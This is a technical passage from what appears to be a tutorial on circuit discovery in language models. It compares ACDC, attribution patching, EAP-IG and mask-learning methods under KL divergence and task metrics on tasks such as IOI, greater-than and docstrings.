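With corrupted activations, ACDC agrees much better with the human circuits under KL divergence on two of the three tasks. On docstrings the difference is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about which metric works better. According to the text, it is the task metric, but in the table KL divergence is ahead by 0.010. With zero ablation, the task metric is ahead on docstrings. Neither metric seems to have a clear advantage on that task.

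Importance scoring does better with the task metric than with KL divergence on all three tasks, most clearly on IOI. One likely reason is that it takes the absolute value of each estimated effect, so a negative head with a large effect on the logit difference ranks high, whereas ACDC removes it. Importance scoring also measures every component in the intact model, so a decision about one component can't distort the measurement of the next. Its figures deserve some caution, because they barely differ between the two halves of the table even though its formula includes the replacement value. A third method, which learns a mask over the components, did worse with the task metric only on IOI.

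Zero ablation lowers every ACDC score in the table except the one for greater-than with the task metric. On IOI with KL divergence, the score falls from 0.869 to 0.539, a larger drop than changing the metric causes. But ACDC did better with zeros on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. It scored a perfect 1.000 on both with zeros, compared with 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. No replacement value is best for every model, and a metric that does better with one type of ablation may not do better with another.

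ACDC's best-known result on greater-than came from the same metric that gave the 0.461, a score that looks worse than guessing. With probability difference and a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the human circuit. They make up 26% of that circuit's 262 edges and cover all five of its component types.

The low area may be partly due to how Conmy and colleagues drew the curve. They joined the points with steps, a pessimistic choice that gives a smaller area than straight lines. If the 68-edge circuit were the only one between the empty graph and the full graph, the area would be 0.26 with steps and 0.63 with straight lines. A low area can therefore result from large gaps between the circuits found at different thresholds.

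The gap between the metrics is also smaller for nodes (whole components) than for edges. When the same team scored ACDC only on whether it had found the right nodes, it scored 0.890 with KL divergence and 0.766 with the task metric on greater-than, and 0.880 and 0.777 on IOI. Much of the error with the task metrics is therefore in how the search connects the components.

A later rerun found almost no gap between the two metrics. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary ACDC as a baseline for a version meant to be faster because it does most of the arithmetic at low precision. The ordinary version scored 0.98 with KL divergence and 0.97 with the task metric on IOI, 0.91 and 0.87 on greater-than, and 0.95 and 0.94 on docstrings. KL divergence was still ahead on all three tasks, but by no more than 0.04.

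The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The 2025 paper scores an edge by the absolute change in the metric, which would keep edges that lower the logit difference. But Conmy and colleagues had tried a similar rule on IOI, removing an edge only if the metric changed by less than $\tau$ in either direction, and it did even worse than the ordinary rule for logit difference. The baseline's score with KL divergence on IOI also rose from 0.869 to 0.98, so something other than the treatment of the task metric must have changed. So far, the difference between the two metrics has been in the same direction but has varied in size.

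### Circuits that outperform the model

The most serious problem with maximising the logit difference is that nothing stops the search at the model's own value. On the single IOI template that Conmy and colleagues used, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 4.11, which corresponds to odds of about 61 to 1 in favour of the right name. Some circuits they recovered using logit difference as the metric exceeded 15, or odds of over 3 million to 1. This happened only in circuits with few edges.

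A circuit like that can't be a good account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, because GPT-2 small's own logit difference is much smaller. The rule for removing edges makes such results likely. Whenever removing an edge raises the logit difference, $F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H)$ is negative, so the search removes the edge at any threshold. It then compares the next removal with this new circuit, never with the original model.

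The search with logit difference didn't recover the negative name movers at any threshold. These heads lower the logit difference, so removing them improves it.

An obvious remedy is to ask the circuit to match the model's logit difference. The rule then becomes

$$|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(G)| - |F(H) - F(G)| < \tau$$

Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 and a head contributes 1.5 to it. If the current circuit's logit difference is also 3.5, removing the head lowers it to 2.0, and the search keeps the head. If earlier removals have raised the circuit's logit difference to 5.0, removing the same head lowers it to 3.5, and the search discards the head because the result matches the model.

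Conmy and colleagues found this approach unstable. In one run they describe, using an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5, while they took the model's value to be 3.55. They describe that version as maximising the logit difference, so the run isn't a clean test of the matching rule. But it does show that a circuit's logit difference can cross the model's value during a search, which is enough to cause the problem.

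A search with KL divergence can also lose a head when one removal cancels another, which is how the search over three heads lost its name mover. The paper points out that the matching rule becomes the ordinary rule when $F$ is the KL divergence, because $F(G)$ is then zero and $F$ is never negative. KL divergence does make such cancellations harder, because two changes have to offset each other across the whole vocabulary instead of in a single number. That may be why Conmy and colleagues found it the more robust choice.

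### Negative heads under KL divergence

KL divergence penalises a circuit for being too confident, which should favour keeping the negative heads, but in practice the effect is weak. With a threshold of 0.0575 on IOI, ACDC found a circuit of nine heads, all of which belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. These nine heads are enough to complete the task, but they include neither of the negative name movers.

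Both appeared when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, about a fourteenth of that value. The circuit then had 443 edges and included many heads absent from the human analysis, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Those heads may be false positives, or they may do something the human researchers missed, but a score based on agreement with the human circuit treats them as errors in both cases.

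KL divergence probably makes the negative heads hard to find because it shrinks small effects when the circuit is close to the full model. Head 11.10 is in the last layer, so the search tests its edge to the output early, before much of the model has been removed.

Later in the search, the circuit has usually lost some helpful components. Suppose earlier removals have lowered Mary's logit by 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.086. Removing the negative head now restores the logit and brings the divergence back to zero, so the search would remove the head at any threshold.

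Very low thresholds depend on KL divergences so small that a computer may not calculate them accurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* tested this by scoring the edges of GPT-2 one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic. In GPT-2 small, 19% of the scores on IOI and 46% on greater-than were negative or off by more than 10%, as were 59% of the scores on IOI in GPT-2 medium. But the errors were in scores below about 0.000001, thousands of times smaller than the threshold at which the search recovered the negative heads, so they can't explain the extra heads in the 443-edge circuit.

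Lower precision does more damage. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the 1,000 top-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. In the 2025 rerun of ACDC with 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the area under the curve on IOI fell to 0.53 with KL divergence and 0.58 with the task metric.

A different numerical problem affects only KL divergence. If a token's probability rounds to zero, the divergence can become infinite, and the search can no longer compare removals. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, a small open model, so it leaves KL divergence out of its main results. Its experiments with KL divergence led to the same conclusions.

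### A docstring circuit that gets the answer wrong

The docstring task shows in more detail what each metric recovers. The researchers who first analysed it by hand identified eight important heads in a four-layer model and suggested how they were connected, but lacked the software to test individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the circuit from that description, leaving out two heads that were irrelevant on these prompts, and compared it with three circuits from ACDC.

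| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Human circuit, suggested edges only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Human circuit, all edges between its heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |

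The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one human researchers found. It contains heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 from their analysis, as well as head 1.0, which they later added to improve performance. It misses only head 1.2, which they considered helpful but not essential. But its logit difference is −1.7, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one.

The finished circuit is poor by both metrics, since its KL divergence of 1.2 is also large. The search ended there because a threshold of 0.095 allows many removals that are tolerable individually but together ruin the behaviour. The human circuit has almost the same scores on both metrics. ACDC recovered the human hypothesis about the edges, but that hypothesis leaves out much of what the model needs for the behaviour.

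The 98-edge circuit found with logit difference keeps two-thirds of the model's logit difference. It also has a lower KL divergence than the 34-edge circuit, but this is weak evidence about the metrics because it has nearly three times as many edges. The 464-edge version of the human circuit is a better comparison. The 98-edge circuit does better than it on both metrics with 79% fewer edges, even though the search did not use KL divergence. Its logit difference also stays below the model's on this task, while the 258-edge circuit found with KL divergence slightly exceeds the model's. Searching with logit difference therefore doesn't always fail as it did on IOI.

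The replacement value again had a large effect. With the same metric and threshold but zeros in place of corrupted activations, ACDC returned a circuit with 177 edges, a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.895.

### What the search has recovered

A high AUC shows that ACDC selected many of the same edges as human researchers. How well this measures ACDC's performance depends on how accurate the human circuit is, and Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

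Some of those edges were never tested in an experiment. The human analysis of IOI grouped heads by function and drew connections between the groups. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, for a total of 1,041. For greater-than, they left out many connections from early layers because including them would have more than doubled the circuit. The AUC depends on these decisions. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, encoded circuits from the same human analyses and got 963 edges for IOI, 235 for greater-than and 24 for docstrings, compared with 37 in the earlier docstring circuit.

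They also tested how often the human circuits give the model's answer on new prompts when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time, but the docstring circuit only 34%. ACDC's docstring circuits, cut to the same size, averaged 36%. The docstring circuit is therefore the least trustworthy reference, even though the docstring task has the highest AUC in the original comparison. The greater-than and IOI results are better evidence about the metrics, although Geng and colleagues also found that KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference can all rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher.

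Researchers can evaluate circuits without a human reference by measuring how few edges a circuit needs to stay close to the model. Conmy and colleagues did this for *induction*, the continuation of a phrase that has already occurred, as when "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley". They used a two-layer model with 305 edges and measured KL divergence on held-out text. For circuits of 20 edges or more, ACDC gave the best trade-off between size and divergence. The trade-off looked much the same when they scored the same circuits by the log probability of the right token, so the choice of metric for the final score made little difference on this task.

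A low divergence could still come from edges that can produce the right output but aren't the ones the model uses. To check, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed the behaviour, and ran the searches again with the original model's output as the target. A method that does well on the shuffled network is constructing the behaviour from the available edges. All the methods did much better on the real network, but the learned masks and importance scoring with zero ablation also made progress on the shuffled one. ACDC seemed less prone to this.

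A researcher can also test some of a circuit's implications without ablating anything. Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit implied that two middle-layer heads move information about the name to the word "is", and that two later heads read it from there. In ordinary runs of the model, the heads did attend to those words, and path patching gave further support for the route through "is". The attention patterns are stronger evidence than a good score on the metric that the search minimised, because the search did not use them to select edges.

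None of these tests requires the circuit to be the only one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC repeatedly on one copying task and got different sets of edges that appeared to perform the same computation. If several circuits are equally good, a search can return a valid circuit that lacks many of the human-found edges, and it will get a low AUC as a result. This could explain part of the gap between KL divergence and logit difference on IOI. It does not explain the circuits with logit differences above 15, because they differ from the model in the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

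## Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a new forward pass for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has over 32,000 edges, so testing each one once on 1,000 prompts takes over 32 million passes. Exact patching is impractical in larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

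### A linear estimate of the patching effect

*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects together. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating a patch as a small change, so that the metric responds almost in a straight line. In the notation used for noising and denoising, the estimate for noising is

$$M(c, z(c)) - M(c, z(k)) \approx \big(z(c) - z(k)\big)\cdot \nabla_z M(c, z(c))$$

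The gradient $\nabla_z M$ measures how fast the metric changes with each entry of the activation $z$. Backpropagation computes it for every activation in the model in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and estimating the effects then takes only simple arithmetic. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than running each patch separately, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

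To estimate a denoising effect, the researcher keeps the same activation difference but takes the gradient on the corrupted run, as Nanda did. The two estimates differ for the same reason that the exact effects do. For example, an OR gate can be written as $A + B - AB$. Its slope in $A$ is 0 on the clean run, where both inputs are 1, and 1 on the corrupted run, where both are 0. The same is true of its slope in $B$, so the noising estimate misses both inputs and the denoising estimate finds both.

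Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the method to edges. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a small change to any of those outputs affects it in the same way. Every edge into component $v$ therefore shares one gradient, the gradient with respect to $v$'s input, which we can call $g_v$. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\big(z_u(c) - z_u(k)\big)\cdot g_v$$

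*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) takes the absolute value of this score, averages it over prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that EAP with task metrics agreed with the human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

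The estimates themselves were poor. On the docstring task, with logit difference as the metric, a line fitted to the exact and estimated scores had an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52, so the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, and the low slope reflects weak agreement between them. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but it doesn't show that the estimates are generally too large.

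Some edges had inflated scores, especially those from the embeddings, where the logit difference levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

### The vanishing gradient of KL divergence

Syed and colleagues used task metrics because the method can't work with KL divergence from the clean run. The derivative of that divergence with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its clean probability, which is zero on the clean run. By the chain rule, the gradient at every earlier activation is also zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

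In the model with four tokens, removing the name mover lowers Mary's logit by 2. The table compares the actual change in each metric with the linear estimate from the clean run.

| Metric | Slope in Mary's logit | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Log probability | 0.17 | −0.34 | −0.73 |
| Probability | 0.14 | −0.28 | −0.43 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

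The slope of the logit difference is 1 whatever the model predicts. The slope of log probability is $1 - p(r)$, which shrinks as $p(r)$ rises, so this metric has a milder version of the same problem. The estimate for logit difference is exact here only because the example starts from the head's effect on the logits. In a real transformer, the layers between the head and the logits introduce errors.

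### Averaging gradients over blended inputs

A zero gradient can also mislead with other metrics, if the metric is flat at the clean activation but changes further along. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore adapted *integrated gradients*, a method that finds which input tokens matter to a prediction by averaging the gradient over points between two inputs.

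Let $e_c$ and $e_k$ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on $m$ blends of the two and scores an edge by

$$\big(z_u(c) - z_u(k)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_v\Big(e_k + \tfrac{j}{m}(e_c - e_k)\Big)$$

The last blend, $j = m$, is the clean prompt, so $m = 1$ gives ordinary EAP. With KL divergence, the gradient is still zero at that blend but not at the others, where the output differs from the clean output.

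The result is no longer an estimate of the exact noising effect, though. Exact noising corrupts one edge and leaves everything else clean, whereas a blended prompt partly corrupts the whole network. Suppose the corrupted prompt in the four-token example has logits of 1 for "Mary" and 4 for "John", and the logits move in a straight line as the embeddings blend. Suppose also that corrupting a head changes the logits as much as removing it did. The five-step scores are then:

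| Head corrupted | Exact KL divergence | Gradient at the clean prompt | Five blended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| General name head | 0.32 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Negative head | 0.06 | 0 | −0.35 |

The negative head has a negative score because "Mary" is too unlikely on the blended prompts, and corrupting this head would make "Mary" more likely. The score can therefore be positive or negative, as with KL divergence in denoising. Ranked by absolute value, the negative head also moves ahead of the general name head, although its exact KL divergence is much smaller. EAP-IG with KL divergence may thus find negative heads that an exact search with the same metric would discard. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares many attribution methods, calls a version of the formula for whole components "technically mathematically incorrect".

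Hanna and colleagues chose five steps after finding that any number above two gave similar circuits. Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. Three steps may be too few in other settings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a fine-tuned model with a KL loss. Its main result, a difference in how similar certain attributions are, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with three and 0.31 with four, then stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 with five to seven.

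### KL divergence against the task metrics

To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small and replaced everything outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. They scored each circuit's *faithfulness* by the task metric, scaled so that the full model scores 1 on the original prompts and 0 on the corrupted ones. They also used KL divergence instead of the task metric to find circuits with EAP-IG and exact patching, but still scored those circuits by the task metric.

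| Task | Task metric | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | Exact patching soon passes 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | Logit difference | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
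| Subject–verb agreement | Probability difference | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of an object | Probability difference | At 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway to full faithfulness and EAP-IG with KL reaches it |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although the circuit needs it. Many of the heads EAP selected had no inputs in the circuit, so Hanna and colleagues pruned them. When EAP selected 100 or 200 edges, pruning removed the whole circuit. When each method selected 1,000 edges, 807 remained after pruning for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG with the task metric and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

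KL divergence did well in this comparison. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, and every one came from either exact patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence. This is fairly strong evidence for KL divergence, because they measured faithfulness with the task metric, which gave an advantage to EAP-IG with that metric. Many later comparisons lack the safeguard of testing KL divergence against a different metric. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG with KL divergence optimises the same quantity that researchers usually use to judge the finished circuit.

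Two of the results are harder to interpret. On IOI, the paper reports that EAP-IG falls short of exact patching with logit difference but not with KL divergence. KL divergence could be improving EAP-IG or making exact patching worse. On the task about categories, where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a word like "gems", neither version of exact patching matched EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done better by leaving out heads that lower the score.

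EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, but not because it estimated each edge better. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, always higher than EAP's, but its errors weren't consistently smaller and its ranking of all the edges was worse. It ranked edges better only near the top, roughly among the first 50. Syed and colleagues found that EAP agreed closely with human circuits, but a circuit can do so and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the human IOI circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero, and the one for greater-than reached 51%.

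### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They consider these misses worse than false positives, because a researcher can check the top-ranked components by exact patching but can't check all the rest.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is *saturated attention*. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and scores one 6 higher than the other, so the softmax gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers the weight to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at 0.998, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.015, about a thirtieth of the true change. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward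 passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the metric by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a fifth, the estimate is zero. Kramár and colleagues address this with *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −2.5, the estimate is 3, which makes the head easier to detect.

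Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log probability of the right token as the metric. Ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other methods they tried, such as patching components in random groups. Recomputing attention helped most with queries and keys. GradDrop helped on single pairs of prompts but less on averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

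They note that logit difference might have favoured attribution patching, since that metric is linear in the final logits. Neither correction would work for KL divergence, because its gradient with respect to the attention weights is also zero on the clean run.

### Recent comparisons with exact patching

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, using the log probability of the right token as the metric. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, they divided the mean error by the range of exact effects. For attribution patching, the result was 15–22% on IOI, 7–44% on greater-than and 42–69% on factual recall.

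Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. It takes one more backward pass per component. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. Some of the results from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, are:

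| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of these models, overshoots in Pythia-410M unless it is applied in steps, and barely helps with factual recall. According to the paper's text, one step cuts the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but in its full table the error falls by more than 62% in only one of the 14 cases.

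Large errors don't always spoil the ranking. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads in the reference set. Head 4.11, a previous token head, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how later layers respond to a patch, and little to non-linearity at the patched component itself. Recomputing attention, as in AtP\*, can still help with queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. Adding a second-order term would also give KL divergence a non-zero score at the clean output, where the first-order term is zero.

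Changing to logit difference doesn't remove these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used that metric and found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. It also found that errors on one prompt often share a sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task. A few exact patches can therefore correct the estimates for unpatched components. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For average effects on factual completion in two Qwen models, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error by 75–79%.

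For some tasks, researchers have returned to exact patching. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies how models close brackets in code. In its preliminary tests, EAP and similar methods found no reasonably faithful circuits, as measured by the correct token's logit. It therefore patched attention heads exactly, and kept all the MLP layers in the circuit to limit computation. More accurate estimates might not have solved the problem, because they still describe one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when everything outside it is patched at the same time.

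## Finding mechanisms by minimising a KL loss

We can score whole sets of components instead of scoring components one at a time, and look for the smallest set that reproduces the model's output when all other components are switched off.

### One loss for the whole set

Let $p_x$ be the model's output distribution on prompt $x$, and $q_{x,S}$ its distribution when the researcher keeps only the components in $S$ and ablates the rest. The search minimises

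$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, q_{x,S})\big] + \lambda\,|S|$$

where $|S|$ is the number of components kept and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. If the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts, the first term is an ordinary noising effect with $-\mathrm{KL}$ as the metric, and the mediator is everything outside $S$. So the method still depends on interventions. It differs from patching heads one at a time in treating many mediators as one, and it usually differs in the metric too, but these are separate choices. A researcher can search jointly with logit difference, or patch single heads and read off the KL divergence.

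The three heads of the four-token example show what a joint search does. Suppose each head costs 0.1.

| Heads kept | KL divergence | KL plus 0.1 per head |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0.300 |
| Name mover and general name head | 0.056 | 0.256 |
| General name head | 0.086 | 0.186 |
| Name mover | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| None | 0.783 | 0.783 |

The search keeps only the general name head, as ACDC did with KL divergence. Its answer no longer depends on the order of testing, but removing the name mover and the negative head together still raises the KL loss only slightly. A joint search doesn't keep both inputs of an OR gate either, because one input is enough to preserve the output and the penalty removes the other.

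### Learned masks

With 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, nobody can try every subset. Instead, researchers give each edge a *mask* between 0 and 1 and adjust all the masks together by gradient descent. If $a_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the masked run and $z_u(k)$ its value on the corrupted prompt, component $v$ receives

$$m_{uv}\,a_u + (1 - m_{uv})\,z_u(k)$$

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces what it carries. The slope of the KL loss with respect to this mask is

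$$\big(a_u - z_u(k)\big)\cdot g_v$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. This is the edge attribution patching score with KL divergence as the metric. Attribution patching computes it once, in the intact model, where it is zero. Mask learning recomputes it after every update, and once the sparsity penalty has pushed some masks below 1, the loss has a slope to follow.

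Cao, Sanh and Rush designed *subnetwork probing* in 2021 to find a part of a model from which a linear classifier could still read linguistic information. To compare it with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, trained the masks on KL divergence or the task metric, and blended in corrupted activations as well as zeros. The masks applied to whole nodes, and the circuit included every edge between the surviving nodes. Its agreement with the human-found edges, as area under the curve, was:

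| Task | Corrupted activations, KL | Corrupted activations, task metric | Zeros, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.428 |
| Greater-than | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.163 |
| IOI | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.486 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC scored about 0.05 higher than the masks on every task. Switching to the task metric lowered ACDC's score by 0.39 on greater-than and 0.28 on IOI, while the masks' score rose slightly on greater-than and fell by 0.12 on IOI. The masks were more stable partly because they mask nodes, but when Conmy and colleagues scored only nodes, ACDC still lost 0.12 on greater-than and 0.10 on IOI, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the masks. A joint search therefore seems less sensitive to the metric, though it was very sensitive to the replacement value.

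*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives each edge its own mask. It stores all the earlier outputs separately instead of summing them in one residual stream, which takes more memory but lets each component read its own mixture of clean and corrupted values.

The number of edges kept is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Edge Pruning avoids this problem by using random masks. For each edge, it draws a random number, passes it through a sigmoid with a learned offset, stretches the output to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1. Many masks are then exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent can change how often this happens. A second set of masks can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges together, because training with edge masks alone had difficulty reaching small circuits. After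 training, Edge Pruning uses a threshold to set every mask to 0 or 1.

On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues trained on 200 examples and tested on 36,084 others. Edge Pruning found a circuit that matched the KL divergence of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. On the single-template version and on gendered pronouns, it clearly beat the other methods only for very small circuits. Its circuits also scored higher than those of ACDC and edge attribution patching on logit difference or probability difference in all four tasks. These scores are better evidence of the circuits' quality than KL divergence, because Edge Pruning did not train on those metrics.

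The method also scales to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code with 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues had the model evaluate Boolean expressions, prompting it with either an instruction or worked examples. For each type of prompt, a circuit with about 0.04% of the edges, or some 1,500, matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit worked well on the other type of prompt.

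### Fitting the replacement values as well

Li and Janson also fit the values that replace the ablated components. Their *ablation loss gap* is the loss after ablation minus the loss of the intact model. With KL divergence from the intact model as the loss, the second term is zero. For a circuit $S$ under optimal ablation, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}}(S) = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, q_{x,S,a})\big]$$

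where $a$ contains one constant for each component. The best constants depend on the circuit, so ACDC would have to refit them for every edge it tested. Learning the masks and the constants together avoids this.

The search method, *uniform gradient sampling*, keeps an estimate of the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. When the estimate is 0.5, the method keeps the edge intact in 37.5% of training runs, removes it completely in 37.5%, and blends it with its replacement in a random proportion in the remaining 25%. The gradients from the blended cases update the estimate. This tests each edge alongside many combinations of the other edges, which neither ACDC nor attribution patching does.

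The search found a 385-edge circuit for IOI with a KL divergence of 0.220 under counterfactual ablation. The circuit has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence, and 48% lower divergence than the best ACDC circuit of similar size. Both methods used KL divergence and the same replacement values, so the improvement comes from the search.

Fitting the constants lowered the loss further. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best divergence with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The human-found circuits also compared much better with the best circuits under optimal ablation. At the same size, the best circuit's gap was 29% lower than the human-found circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. Under the other ablation methods, circuits with fewer edges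 than the human-found ones had gaps 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than.

Li and Janson conclude that older methods overstate the damage, partly because they consider the circuits that people found by hand good. But a fitted constant can also supply output that the model needs. If the general name head raises every name's logit by 2 on every IOI prompt, its best constant is its usual output. Ablating the head then does no damage and the search drops it, even though the model still depends on that output. Li and Janson warn that optimal ablation may also bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, where spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

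### Matching the model and matching the labels

All these losses use the model's own output as the target. A loss of this kind is called a *behavioural loss*, a name that comes from research on *degeneracy*, the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) builds on singular learning theory, which measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss. The theory's predictions apply directly only at a global minimum, which real training doesn't normally reach. A behavioural loss compares the altered network's outputs with those of the trained network instead of with labels. It is zero at the trained weights and can't be lower anywhere else, so the trained network is at a global minimum of this loss.

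A loss on the true labels measures something different from the KL loss. In the four-token example, suppose "Mary" is the true next word in a fraction $f$ of such sentences. Removing the negative head raises Mary's logit by 1 and the log of the summed exponentials by 0.887, so the cross-entropy (the average negative log probability of the true next word) changes by $0.887 - f$.

| Question | Measure | Effect of removing the negative head |
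|---|---|---|
| What makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John"? | Logit difference | Rises by 1 |
| What does the model need to reproduce its output on these prompts? | KL divergence from the model | Rises by 0.056 |
| What does the model need to predict the true next word? | Cross-entropy on labels | Changes by $0.887 - f$ |

On a set of prompts where "Mary" is always right, $f$ is 1 and removing the head lowers the cross-entropy by 0.11. If "Mary" is right only 70% of the time, removing the head raises it by 0.19. If we replace $f$ with the model's own probability, 0.831, removing the head raises the cross-entropy by 0.056, which is the KL divergence. The head can therefore worsen predictions on the curated prompts and improve them in ordinary text, while being part of the model's behaviour in both.

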